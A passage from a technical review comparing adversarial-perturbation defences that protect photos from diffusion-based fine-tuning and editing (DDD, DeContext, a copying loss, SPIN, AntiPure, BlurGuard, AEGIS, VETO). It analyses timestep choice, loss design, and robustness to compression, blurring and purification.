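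Errors that carry forward help explain why early steps are better targets than late ones, but not why targeting the first three steps together did worse than targeting the first alone, since an error at the first step can carry forward in both cases. That difference must come from the gradient conflict or some other interaction.

### A narrow range for inpainting

DDD, Son and colleagues' defence against inpainting, also concentrates on the high-noise stage, with nearly all of its timesteps within 20 of t = 720. The perturbation pushes the hidden states of the network's self-attention layers away from their average for the unperturbed photo.

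Son and colleagues chose this range partly because the early stage determines the layout, but they also had to allow for the inpainting model's strength setting. At a strength of 1, the model starts from pure noise. At 0.8, it starts at about t = 800 and skips the noisiest fifth of the process. Edits at both strengths therefore pass through a target of 720, while an edit at 0.8 would miss a target near 1,000.

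A perturbation built for so few timesteps also has to work at others. To check whether this was plausible, Son and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main pattern in the hidden states across all timesteps, then measured how closely each timestep matched it. They concluded that the early timesteps were similar enough for disruption at one to spread to its neighbours, but not necessarily to the whole diffusion process. The analysis averaged only three examples.

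Similar hidden states make aligned gradients more likely but don't guarantee them. DDD's paper also doesn't compare narrow and wide timestep ranges. DDD disrupted edits more than PhotoGuard did and took less than a third of the time, but it also used a different loss. Its results show that a narrow range can be enough for a strong defence, but they don't show that a wider one would be worse.

### Little difference between three sets

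The universal perturbation by Lee et al. seems to depend much less on the choice of timesteps. At every PGD step, their method sums the gradients from five timesteps before taking the sign, as DADiff does with 25. The table compares edits of protected photos with edits of the originals, so higher LPIPS and lower SSIM mean better protection.

| Timesteps | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.600 | 0.354 |
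| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 (default) | 0.606 | 0.332 |
| 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 0.597 | 0.370 |

The default set is slightly better on both measures. For comparison, removing one of the method's two losses lowered LPIPS from 0.606 to 0.585 or 0.490, depending on which loss remained.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the timesteps are numbered. On the usual scale of 1,000 timesteps, the image still has a weight of 0.98 at t = 50, so the network receives nearly the same input for every set and similar results are unsurprising. But Lee et al. also use 50 inference steps, and the last set ends at 50, so the numbers may refer to those steps instead. If they do, the sets cover very different stages of diffusion, and the result is good evidence that the position of the timesteps matters little for this loss.

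Each set contains five timesteps, so the test doesn't show whether one timestep would do better or worse than five. Sharing a perturbation across many photos probably isn't enough to make timesteps unimportant, because DRIFT's patch also had to work across a pool of 696 camera images, and the choice of denoising steps affected it greatly.

### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning and editing need different perturbations. Fine-tuning trains a model at every timestep, so if a perturbation covers only a few, the model can still learn at the others. An editing or video model is already trained, and a large early error may be enough to spoil its output. Tae and Lee describe a similar contrast for robots. FlowHijack, an attack that retrains the model to plant a backdoor, needs a wide range of early steps, while their patch for a frozen model works best with one.

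For photos, this explanation is still conjecture, because none of these studies tests narrow and wide ranges against both fine-tuning and editing. SimAC also fits it poorly, because it protects against fine-tuning but selects a limited set of timesteps, mostly at small t.

How the photo enters the model may matter more than whether the model's weights change. DreamBooth training mixes the photo's latent with noise, so the perturbation fades as t grows. I2V-DETACH adds noise only to the video latents and gives the network the photo's latent without noise. DDD's inpainting model receives the kept part of the photo as a separate input at every step, and the robot's model receives its camera images separately from the noisy movements. In the last three cases, the perturbation can reach the network at full strength even when the rest of the input is almost pure noise.

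This would explain why SimAC favours small t while the other three methods favour the high-noise stage. The models do take in the photo differently, but the effect of this on the best timesteps is conjecture. One test would be to measure gradient size at each timestep in an image-to-video model, as Wang and colleagues did for Anti-DreamBooth. If the explanation is right, the gradients should shrink much less towards large t than they do in Anti-DreamBooth.

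Gradient conflict has better support, but only in the robot-control model. Lee and colleagues, Son and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues (for DADiff) don't report cosines between gradients at different timesteps. Averaging could work in DADiff even if its gradients disagree, because the largest may outweigh the rest. Computing the cosines between its 25 gradients would show whether they agree, and would need no new training.

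The evidence on errors that carry forward has the same limit. Tae and Lee measured how such errors grow in robot movements, while the explanation for I2V-DETACH relies on the general observation that early denoising settles the structure of a video. A comparable test would give the video model the protected photo for the first 10% of denoising and the original for the rest. If the finished video still failed to resemble the photo, the early damage alone would be enough to cause the failure.

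## FLUX.1 Kontext: different losses under one perturbation procedure

The effect of a loss is hard to isolate when the radius, number of steps and target model also differ between papers. *Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) holds most of these fixed. It uses nearly the same PGD procedure with four losses to protect photos against two image editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit. Three of the losses come from earlier work, and the fourth, introduced in the paper, pushes the editor to copy the photo instead of editing it.

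### How these editors use a photo

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that needs neither a mask nor fine-tuning. The user supplies a photo and an instruction, such as putting the person in a snowy street. An autoencoder turns the photo into tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, so a 512 × 512 photo becomes 1,024 tokens. The editor appends these to another 1,024 tokens for the new picture, which start as noise, and processes both together with the text. Every denoising step takes in the photo's tokens without added noise and changes only the new picture's tokens.

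The network has 19 double-stream blocks, which keep separate weights for text and images, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. In every block, each token of the new picture divides its attention among the text, the new picture and the photo, in shares that add up to 1. FIBO Edit works in much the same way, but it takes a structured description of the edit written by a separate vision-language model.

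Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, measured gradients in FLUX.1 Kontext at each timestep. The gradient with respect to the photo's tokens was larger at large t, and the gradient with respect to the new picture dominated at small t. This supports the suggested explanation for I2V-DETACH, that the high-noise stage is a good target when the photo reaches the network without noise, though the measurement covers only a few samples and one prompt.

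### The four losses

PhotoGuard uses the loss from its encoder attack, which pulls the photo's latent towards that of a grey image. This loss doesn't involve the rest of the editor.

DeContext, the method of Shen and colleagues, tries to stop the model from using the photo when it generates the new picture, so that the result is a realistic picture of somebody else. It maximises 1 − r, where r is the average share of the new picture tokens' attention that goes to the photo in the first 26 single-stream blocks. Each step draws one of 60 instructions, a timestep between 980 and 999, and fresh noise.

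The third loss attacks the editor's training objective. The editor first makes a clean edit from the original photo, with latent z*. The procedure mixes z* with noise n and then maximises the error in the predicted velocity when the editor sees the protected photo:

‖v(z_t, protected photo) − (n − z*)‖²

Shen and colleagues introduced this loss as a baseline and named it Diff-PGD. It is unrelated to the 2023 Diff-PGD of Xue and colleagues, which denoises the perturbed image to make the changes look natural. "Flow-matching loss" is a clearer name. In the original test, the loss caused only mild blur and changes in lighting.

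The copying loss increases attention to the photo, while DeContext reduces it. Suppose a token of the new picture places 0.3 of its attention on the text instruction, 0.4 on the new picture and 0.3 on the photo. If DeContext removed the photo's share entirely, rescaling the rest would leave 0.43 for the instruction and 0.57 for the new picture, so the instruction would have more influence. If the copying loss moved all the attention to the photo, the instruction would get none.

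Abdel Magid and colleagues first made both changes by hand inside FLUX.1 Kontext. Without attention to the photo, the editor still produced plausible pictures that matched the instruction. With all attention on the photo in the early blocks, it reproduced the photo, and when they replaced the photo with a black image, the output was black.

Their loss finds a perturbation with a similar effect. It maximises

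−average of (1 − m)²

where m is the share of attention that one token gives to the photo. Squaring the shortfall for each token separately keeps a good average from hiding a few bad tokens. A token with m = 0.1 pulls on the gradient nine times as hard as one with m = 0.9. On FLUX.1 Kontext the loss covers the first ten double-stream blocks, so each step can stop there instead of running the whole network. It needs no pool of instructions, only an empty one.

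### Results at a radius of 12/255

The pixel values run from −1 to 1, and each step moves them by 0.005, or about 0.64/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. If the radius of 12/255 were also on the −1-to-1 scale, the PSNR couldn't fall below 32.6 dB. The measured values are between 28.7 and 30.2 dB, so the radius must be 12/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows a PSNR as low as 26.5 dB.

The procedures differ slightly. PhotoGuard starts from a random perturbation and reduces its step size during the run. The copying loss runs for 1,000 steps, and the others run for 800.

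The test used 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body photos, with 15 instructions for each. A vision-language model classified an edit as successful only if it followed the instruction, kept the person and the unrelated content, and had no major artefacts, so a lower success rate means better protection.

| Loss | FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | FLUX.1 Kontext, full body | FIBO Edit, portraits | FIBO Edit, full body |
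|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Flow matching | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| Copying | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

The next table gives the visibility of the perturbations on full-body photos for FLUX.1 Kontext. The shares of the radius follow from the PSNR.

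| Loss | PSNR | Share of the radius used | LPIPS | Minutes per photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 29.3 dB | 0.73 | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| DeContext | 29.7 dB | 0.70 | 0.424 | 16.4 |
| Flow matching | 30.1 dB | 0.66 | 0.410 | 16.6 |
| Copying | 29.8 dB | 0.69 | 0.389 | 10.8 |

The PSNRs lie within 1 dB of one another, while edit success ranges from 5% to 82%. Here the radius and the PGD procedure largely determine how far the pixels move, and the loss determines how that movement affects editing. LPIPS depends more on the loss than PSNR does. PhotoGuard's perturbation has a far lower LPIPS than the other three, but it provides no protection.

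The copying loss isn't best everywhere. On full-body photos for FIBO Edit, the flow-matching loss left fewer successful edits.

"Copying" also overstates how closely the output matches the original photo. For FLUX.1 Kontext on protected full-body photos, the similarity between the original face and the output face averaged 0.27, compared with 0.78 for edits of unprotected photos. A faithful copy would score close to 1. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the outputs as often "lossy" copies. A face that covers only about 49 of the 1,024 tokens could easily get lost, but the average was only 0.33 even on portraits, where the face is large. Huang and colleagues set a stricter aim for NullEdit, whose output must preserve the person's identity.

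DeContext produced nearly the same face similarity, 0.28, but its outputs matched the requested description almost as well as edits of unprotected photos did. So the editor often still made the requested picture, but with a different person in it. That may be good enough for someone afraid of being shown in a fake scene, but a failed edit is safer for someone who objects to any reuse of the photo.

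### When suppressing attention works

The best-controlled test of the loss changes only whether the perturbation minimises or maximises attention to the photo, keeping the blocks, radius and number of steps the same. Edit success was 80.7% when attention was minimised and 5.1% when it was maximised.

But that comparison is unfair to DeContext because it suppresses attention in the double-stream blocks, where Shen and colleagues had already found suppression to be weak. In their test, similarity to the real face was 0.52 when they targeted all the double-stream blocks and 0.13 when they targeted single-stream blocks 0 to 25. When it targeted its intended blocks, DeContext reached 24.9% in the main comparison. The direction still matters, but its effect is smaller than the gap between 80.7% and 5.1%.

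Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, provide a further reason for caution. They protect photos against FLUX.2, a later editor with 32 billion parameters, by maximising the entropy of the attention between the photo and the new picture. For one token, with a share m going to the other image, this entropy is

m · H(q) − m · log m

where H(q) measures how evenly the token spreads that share. The loss therefore favours attention that is both plentiful and unselective, so that the editor looks everywhere in the photo and picks out nothing in particular.

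At a radius of 4/255, VETO lowered edit success from 81% to 3.3%. Replacing its loss with attention suppression in the same early double-stream block gave about 8.3%. Changing the gradient's path had a larger effect. VETO uses a noisy copy of the protected photo in place of the unfinished picture and sends the gradient back through that copy. Sending it through the photo's own tokens instead raised edit success by 19 percentage points.

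PhotoGuard's loss also did much better on FLUX.2 than on FLUX.1 Kontext, where it had almost no effect. At 12/255 on FLUX.2, it cut the success rate of edits within the original scene from 79% to 18%. The two tests differ in autoencoder, step size, photos and judge, so the cause is unclear. A ranking of losses on one editor may not hold on another, even within the same family.

### What the radius and the steps add

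On full-body photos edited with FLUX.1 Kontext, the copying loss brought edit success close to zero at a radius of 8/255, while DeContext and the flow-matching loss both left it above 50%. DeContext needed a radius of 12/255 to reduce it to 24.9%. A better loss can therefore let the photo's owner use a radius 4/255 smaller, which raises the PSNR floor by 3.5 dB.

After 300 steps, or about 3.2 minutes, the copying loss already beat the finished 800-step runs of the other three losses on all four measures of protection, so its extra 200 steps don't explain its lead.

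Grebe and colleagues varied the number of steps, using 30 photos per editor and a step size of 2/255. The results below are for FLUX.2, where 80% of edits to the unprotected photos succeeded.

| Method and radius | Edit success, 100 steps | Edit success, 800 steps | LPIPS, 100 steps | LPIPS, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeContext, 8/255 | 43.3% | 23.3% | 0.106 | 0.115 |
| DeContext, 12/255 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 0.161 | 0.208 |
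| DeContext, 32/255 | 40.0% | 6.7% | 0.206 | 0.507 |
| VETO, 4/255 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| VETO, 8/255 | 3.3% | 0% | 0.147 | 0.141 |

One photo counts for 3.3 points, so VETO gained almost nothing from another 700 steps, while DeContext gained a lot. This is probably because DeContext uses only one instruction, one timestep and one noise draw per step, so it needs many steps to average over them. VETO uses an empty instruction and averages ten timesteps at every step. Its 100 steps therefore include 1,000 timestep evaluations, more than DeContext's 800 steps do, but take 70 seconds compared with DeContext's 22.5 minutes.

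More steps don't reliably improve DeContext's protection either. On FIBO Edit at 16/255, the edit success rate rose from 13.3% to 30.0% with the longer run.

In the table, going from 100 to 800 steps hardly changes DeContext's LPIPS at 8/255 but more than doubles it at 32/255, making the photo look worse. The increase at 32/255 is probably because the signs change between steps, so most pixels are still far inside the wider limit after 100 steps, and the next 700 spread them out.

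### SPIN's 20 steps

SPIN, the defence by Gu and colleagues, takes only 20 steps of 1/255 at a radius of 8/255. Its loss looks at the predicted edit instead of attention. In a flow-matching editor, a noisy latent is z_t = (1 − t)z_0 + tn and the network predicts the velocity v = n − z_0. A single subtraction then estimates the finished latent:

ẑ_0 = z_t − t · v

For one latent value with z_0 = 2, n = −1 and t = 0.8, the noisy value is −0.4 and the velocity is −3. The estimate is −0.4 + 2.4 = 2, which matches z_0 because the velocity is exact. When the model predicts the velocity at high noise, the estimate is much rougher, but computing it avoids running and backpropagating through the remaining denoising steps.

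SPIN makes such an estimate for four noisy continuations of the same early latent, and PGD maximises the estimates' average cosine distance from the edit of the clean photo. Starting the continuations later made the estimates more accurate but more alike. Gu and colleagues chose the early stage because changes there moved the final edit further.

SPIN made 85% of edits fail on Stable Diffusion 3 and 91% on InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, when tested on instructions not used to build the perturbation. The best competing methods reached 69% and 85%. SPIN took 16 seconds to protect a photo on an RTX 5090, compared with 311 seconds for PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, and the protected photos had an LPIPS of 0.119.

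The failure rates have no baseline for unprotected photos, so some of the edits may have failed even without protection. PhotoGuard's encoder attack doesn't use an instruction, yet its failure rate on Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 58% on the first set of instructions to 67% on the second. The gap between SPIN and its rivals is therefore more informative than the 85% failure rate.

| | SPIN | DeContext | Copying |
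|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 8/255 | 12/255 | 12/255 |
| Step size | 1/255 | 0.64/255 | 0.64/255 |
| Fewest steps that can reach the limit | 8 | 19 | 19 |
| Steps taken | 20 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Time per photo | 16 seconds | 16.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes |

Part of the difference comes from how steps are counted. Each SPIN step needs at least five network predictions, one for the shared starting point and four for the continuations, so 20 steps use at least 100. SPIN's larger steps and smaller radius also let it reach the limit sooner.

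The losses also differ in how random they are. SPIN keeps its instruction and noise fixed, so every step follows the gradient of the same function and there is no randomness to average out. DeContext changes all of its random choices at every step, and the copying loss draws a new timestep and new noise. Once a run is long enough to reach the limit, the number of further steps it needs seems to depend largely on how much random variation in the loss has to be averaged out.

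These results don't prove that 20 steps would protect a photo from FLUX.1 Kontext. Gu and colleagues didn't test SPIN on that editor, and Abdel Magid and colleagues report no 20-step run of their loss. Running the copying loss for 20 steps of 1/255 at a radius of 8/255, with the noise and timestep held fixed, would test this with little compute. For now, 800 steps looks more like a setting carried over from DeContext than a requirement, and a few hundred are enough for the copying loss.

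### Training the model to respond

All of these methods leave the editor unchanged and search for a perturbation that disrupts it. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) change the editor instead. The image owner adds a faint perturbation with an existing tool, Mist, and the model's developer trains the autoencoder to react to it. *GuardDoor* used this approach earlier, and a 2026 survey, *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, presents it as a supplement to defences that rely on the owner alone.

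With a perturbation radius of 2/255, the protected images have a PSNR of 45.1 dB and an LPIPS of 0.010, which makes them practically indistinguishable from the originals. Such a perturbation has little effect on the ordinary Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the LPIPS between edits of protected and clean images is 0.225.

Kang and colleagues then trained the autoencoder to turn protected images into high-contrast patterns while reconstructing other images normally. After this training, the same perturbation gave an LPIPS of 0.751 between the edits. The radius now only has to be large enough for the encoder to detect the perturbation, rather than large enough for the perturbation to disrupt the model by itself.

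Anyone can download an open model and retrain it, and a user who knows the protection tool can make pairs of clean and protected images. Kang and colleagues used 73 Monet paintings to train the encoder to treat protected images as clean ones. One pass through the paintings removed the protection, lowering the LPIPS between edits of the clean and protected images to 0.121.

To resist this, they simulate the attack during training. Simulating three to five updates didn't help, because a real attack soon moves the weights much further. The version that worked first runs a full epoch of the attack, records how far the weights moved, and trains the model to keep its protective response from that point. After 20 epochs of attack, the LPIPS between edits was still 0.622, and 0.495 in a second run.

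The training degrades reconstructions of unprotected images. Compared with the original autoencoder's output, these reconstructions had a PSNR of 30.9 dB after the first training and 25.7 dB after the tamper-resistance training. The second change is larger than a perturbation limited to 12/255 could make to a photo, and it affects every user of the model, including those with no interest in protection.

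Computing time is a smaller obstacle. On a single RTX 5090, the first training takes about 35 hours and the second about 36. The developer would also have to support the tools that people have already used on their published photos. Kang and colleagues tested only Mist, at one radius, and only against an attack that retrains the encoder.

The developer must also apply the defence before the model's first release, because it relies on nobody being able to obtain the unmodified autoencoder. That isn't true of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model in the experiment. Anyone who has the original files can put the old autoencoder back without any training.

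## Protected images after compression, blurring and purification

In most of the tests so far, the model received the protected photo as its owner saved it. Shared photos rarely stay that way, because platforms resize and compress them. Someone who suspects a perturbation can also run purification, in which a diffusion model adds some noise to the photo and then removes it along with much of the perturbation.

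### Why fine patterns disappear

The radius limits how far each pixel value moves but not how quickly the changes alternate from one pixel to the next. A blur that replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour reduces a repeating perturbation of +4, −4, +4, −4 to zero everywhere. The same blur turns one with runs of four, +4, +4, +4, +4, −4, −4, −4, −4, into +2, +4, +4, +2, −2, −4, −4, −2, which keeps 79% of its root-mean-square size. Before the blur, both perturbations had the same radius, used the same share of it and had the same PSNR.

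JPEG compression has a similar effect. It describes each small block of the image as a mixture of broad and fine patterns. It usually rounds the amounts of the fine patterns most coarsely, so the amount of a faint one tends to round to zero.

*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) explains why purifiers can easily remove such perturbations. In natural photos, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so photos have little power at the high frequencies that carry fine detail. Perturbations from existing methods add a lot there. A person may not see the addition, but it stands out in the frequency spectrum, which a purifier can exploit.

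### Blur and JPEG against Anti-DreamBooth

Le and colleagues blurred or compressed VGGFace2 photos protected at their default radius of 0.05 (about 6.4/255), then trained DreamBooth on them. A higher BRISQUE score means worse images.

| Processing | FDFR, training prompt | ISM, training prompt | BRISQUE, training prompt | FDFR, portrait prompt | BRISQUE, portrait prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
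| None | 0.63 | 0.33 | 36.4 | 0.76 | 39.0 |
| Light blur | 0.48 | 0.42 | 42.1 | 0.59 | 42.7 |
| Moderate blur | 0.19 | 0.51 | 42.5 | 0.36 | 38.8 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 37.0 | 0.27 | 30.7 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 30.3 | 0.18 | 13.6 |
| No protection, no processing | 0.07 | 0.63 | 15.6 | 0.21 | 9.6 |

Light blur reduces protection about as much as lowering the radius to 0.03, which gave an FDFR of 0.44 on otherwise untouched photos. JPEG compression at quality 50 removes nearly all of the protection.

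Le and colleagues nevertheless call the robustness "reasonable", because BRISQUE stays high and the generated images are still poor. To support that argument, the table would need to include clean photos with the same blur or compression, because a model trained on blurry photos will produce blurry pictures whether or not the photos were protected. On the portrait prompt, the argument fails even without that comparison, since after JPEG at quality 50 both FDFR and BRISQUE are close to their values for unprotected photos.

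### AntiPure: aiming at the purifier

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) decided against building a perturbation that would pass through purification intact and then disrupt fine-tuning. Purified versions of the same photo vary randomly, and by much more than a protected photo differs from a clean one, so it is very hard to steer the output to a precise target. Computing the gradients also takes up to 25 GB of memory for five consecutive denoising steps on a 256 × 256 image.

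Their method, AntiPure, tries to make the purifier itself damage the photo:

maximise ‖P(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖∞, with no pixel value changing by more than ε

where P is purification. The fine-tuned model then learns the damage along with the face.

The purifier is a harder target than Stable Diffusion. It works directly on pixels, so it has no encoder to exploit. To test how much an encoder matters, Yang and colleagues bypassed it by perturbing Stable Diffusion's latents directly, and the effect on DreamBooth became much weaker. The purifier's weights are also frozen, so the perturbed photos can't corrupt its training. Purification adds too little noise to erase the photo's layout, which leaves only fine detail to disrupt.

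AntiPure doesn't run the whole purification during PGD. It raises a loss at individual timesteps:

L = ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖² + ½ · e^(ᾱ_t − 1) · L_freq + ½ · e^(−d)

The first term is the purifier's ordinary prediction error.

L_freq is the frequency loss. AntiPure estimates the finished image from the predicted noise, cuts it into small patches and splits each patch into frequencies. The loss is the average coefficient of the highest quarter of frequencies, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Raising it adds fine texture to the purifier's output. Because the average keeps each coefficient's sign, raising the loss pushes every patch towards the same pattern, which probably explains the uniform grid that Yang and colleagues observe.

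The last term is the error loss. The network normally uses the timestep to decide how much noise to remove. AntiPure runs it on the same noisy image with the correct timestep and with a false one, 999, and computes the squared distance between the predictions:

d = ‖n_θ(x_t, 999) − n_θ(x_t, t)‖²

As d shrinks to zero, e^(−d) rises to 1. PGD therefore searches for an image on which the network responds almost identically to the two timesteps and is less able to denoise by the right amount.

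### Timesteps that the purifier uses

AntiPure draws t uniformly between 1 and the noisiest timestep that purification reaches. A gradient from a noisier timestep, such as t = 700, would raise the model's error at a timestep the purifier never uses.

SimAC also favours small timesteps, but because their gradients are strong. AntiPure optimises for damage to the purified photo, so the timesteps that matter are those in the purifier's working range. A purifier that added more noise would require a wider range.

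Yang and colleagues don't compare the restricted range with a wider one. Their ablation suggests that targeting the purifier at the right timesteps isn't enough. With the ordinary prediction error alone, ISM after purification and DreamBooth training was 0.596 on VGGFace2, no better than Anti-DreamBooth's 0.594. Adding the frequency loss lowered it to 0.564, and adding both extra losses lowered it to 0.548. On CelebA-HQ, adding only the error loss weakened the protection, raising ISM from 0.629 to 0.649, but adding both losses again gave the best result, 0.611.

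### Results after purification

The tests use 100 PGD steps and a radius of 16/255 on the −1-to-1 scale, which is 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. The table shows how DreamBooth models trained on CelebA-HQ photos changed with longer purification.

| Purification iterations | ISM, Anti-DreamBooth | ISM, AntiPure | BRISQUE, Anti-DreamBooth | BRISQUE, AntiPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 32.7 | 40.3 |
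| 20 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 27.5 | 44.6 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 29.3 | 47.7 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 30.3 | 47.5 |

Clean photos without purification gave an ISM of 0.69 and a BRISQUE of 15.9. In Wang and colleagues' test, which used the same dataset and nominal radius but more PGD steps, Anti-DreamBooth without purification had an ISM of 0.28 and an FDFR of 77%. After purification, FDFR was only 8% to 10%, so nearly all of that protection was gone.

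Yang and colleagues give no result for AntiPure without purification, so we can't calculate how much protection it loses to purification. It does better the longer the purifier runs, which suggests that it would be weak on an unpurified photo. Anti-DreamBooth still had the lower ISM after ten iterations. An owner who doesn't know whether anyone will purify the photo has to choose between the two methods or try to combine them within one L-infinity limit.

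AntiPure also protects photos in a different way, by lowering the quality of the generated pictures, which show speckled or oddly textured skin. Most of the faces still resemble the person, and the FDFR was between 0.07 and 0.09, no higher than for clean photos. Yang and colleagues consider the loss of quality sufficient for people to recognise the pictures as fake, but they report no test with viewers. The comparison also lacks purified clean photos, and purification alone may lower ISM and raise BRISQUE. AntiPure's lead over the other methods is therefore more informative than its distance from the clean baseline. In ISM, that lead is only 0.03 to 0.06 on CelebA-HQ and about 0.05 on VGGFace2.

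It has this lead even though its perturbation is less visible, as measured by LPIPS. At the same radius, the LPIPS between protected and original VGGFace2 photos was 0.176, compared with 0.215 to 0.273 for AdvDM, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC.

### Injecting the perturbation during denoising

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations*, drop the L-infinity limit. They argue that it restricts the perturbation where a larger change would help most. Their method, AEGIS, protects photos against tools that edit facial attributes or swap faces.

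AEGIS adds noise to the photo and has a diffusion model reconstruct it in ten denoising steps. After each step, it adds a multiple of the gradient that makes the manipulation tool's output differ from its output on the original photo. It uses the gradient itself rather than its sign. The remaining denoising steps then smooth the change and fit it to the face.

One ablation varies when injection begins. A defence counts as successful if the tool's output changes by more than a fixed distance.

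| Injection during | PSNR of the protected photo | Success after JPEG | Success after Gaussian blur | Success after downscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 32.2 dB | 67.2% | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| Last three steps | 33.4 dB | 93.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Last five steps | 33.1 dB | 90.0% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Last seven steps | 32.7 dB | 94.4% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| All ten steps | 32.3 dB | 98.4% | 77.2% | 75.6% |

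All five versions succeeded every time on untouched files, so they would have tied in a test without processing. Injecting from the start gave the best survival under JPEG, about five points higher than injecting in the last three steps, but it lost 1.1 dB. It had no such advantage under Gaussian blur or downscaling, where the version that injects only at the last step did best.

AEGIS distorts images more than methods that keep a fixed radius. In tests on CelebA photos against StarGAN, an attribute editor, it had a PSNR of 32.0 dB, while five of its six rivals were between 34.2 and 35.2 dB. The sixth, Anti-Forgery, reached 53.9 dB and also succeeded on every protected photo that wasn't processed afterwards. But averaged over four kinds of processing at many strengths, its success score was 0.15 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for AEGIS.

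The protection from Spread-Spectrum, an older method with a fixed radius, designed to withstand blurring, also survived on StarGAN, at 34.3 dB. Removing the limit was therefore not necessary for survival, at least on StarGAN. AEGIS has a much clearer advantage on HiSD, another attribute editor, where it scores 0.91 against 0.43 for the next best method.

Injection could explain that advantage, but so could two other parts of AEGIS. It blurs the image slightly before computing some of its gradients. It also removes the conflict between the gradient that disrupts the tool and the one that keeps the photo looking natural, much as PCGrad does for denoising steps. Removing this conflict alone raised success after JPEG compression at quality 70 from 65.2% to 73.6%.

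### Radius, iterations or smoothness

*BlurGuard* compares radius and smoothness most directly. The method divides a photo into regions and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each. It first sets the blur to keep the photo's frequency spectrum as close as possible to the original's, then optimises PhotoGuard's encoder loss with a penalty for any remaining spectral difference. Each step follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, because Kim and colleagues found that taking signs added noise once the blur had altered the gradient.

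The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to edit 80 photos. Each protected photo went through seven kinds of processing, and only the result that was worst for the owner was kept. Higher FID and LPIPS between the edits mean better protection.

| Version | Radius | SSIM of the protected photo | FID after processing | LPIPS after processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur (PhotoGuard's loss) | 16/255 | 0.70 | 92.2 | 0.27 |
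| Blur, no spectrum penalty | 4/255 | 0.91 | 28.6 | 0.19 |
| Blur, no spectrum penalty | 16/255 | 0.69 | 114.0 | 0.40 |
| Blur and spectrum penalty | 16/255 | 0.93 | 107.9 | 0.32 |

The radius has the largest effect on survival. Increasing it from 4/255 to 16/255 quadruples the FID, while adding the blur at 16/255 raises the FID by about a quarter. But the larger radius makes the photo look much worse unless the perturbation matches the photo's spectrum. Measured by SSIM, a perturbation at 16/255 with the penalty is about as visible as one at 4/255 without it, and far more of the protection survives. Smoothness therefore helps mainly by making a large radius less visible.

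The radii may not be exact limits on the pixel changes. If no pixel value changed by more than 4/255, the PSNR would be at least 36.1 dB, but Kim and colleagues report 32.0 dB. They apply the limit before the blur, and the blur formula as printed can enlarge the perturbation when the blur is very narrow.

*BlurGuard* keeps 92.9% of its FID after processing, while PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and a fourth method keep 38.5% to 48.4%. This headline result also needs careful reading, because *BlurGuard* ranks last before processing, with an FID of 116.2 against 189.0 to 255.6 for the others. After processing, it leads AdvDM by 107.9 to 98.3.

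Smoother perturbations don't always survive purification better. Yang and colleagues found that SimAC held up less well than Anti-DreamBooth on CelebA-HQ, with an ISM of 0.67 against 0.64, and attributed this to the smoother edges in SimAC's pattern. They give a similar explanation for PhotoGuard. AntiPure relies on high frequencies. Its results may be compatible with those of *BlurGuard*, because BlurGuard fits its perturbation to the texture of each region as well as smoothing it, and AntiPure exploits one particular purifier. AntiPure's fine pattern may also be vulnerable to JPEG compression. Its results were weaker on CelebA-HQ, where the files were JPEGs, and Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to compression.

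Adding iterations seems to be the least reliable way to make a perturbation survive later changes to the image. Kurakin and colleagues' iterative perturbations were more fragile than FGSM's when printed and photographed. In AEGIS, going from 6 to 20 denoising steps raised success after JPEG from 91.2% to 99.2%, but success after Gaussian blur rose only from 75.2% to 77.6%, and PSNR fell by 2.1 dB. Neither result isolates the effect of the number of PGD steps at a fixed radius, which would be simple to test.

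Extra computation seems more useful when it is used to prepare the perturbation for later processing. Peng and colleagues describe MetaCloak, which adapted Anti-DreamBooth by optimising over transformed copies of the photo. Grebe and colleagues did the same for VETO after finding that cropping or JPEG compression could substantially weaken it at 4/255. They compared VETO with DeContext on FLUX.2, with both optimised over transformed copies. The table gives edit success as a share of the rate for unprotected photos, so lower values mean better protection.

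| | VETO, 8/255 | DeContext, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No processing | 3% | 36% |
| Average over cropping, resizing, rotation and JPEG | 31% | 41% |
| JPEG followed by resizing | 55% | 50% |
| LPIPS of the protected photo | 0.190 | 0.272 |

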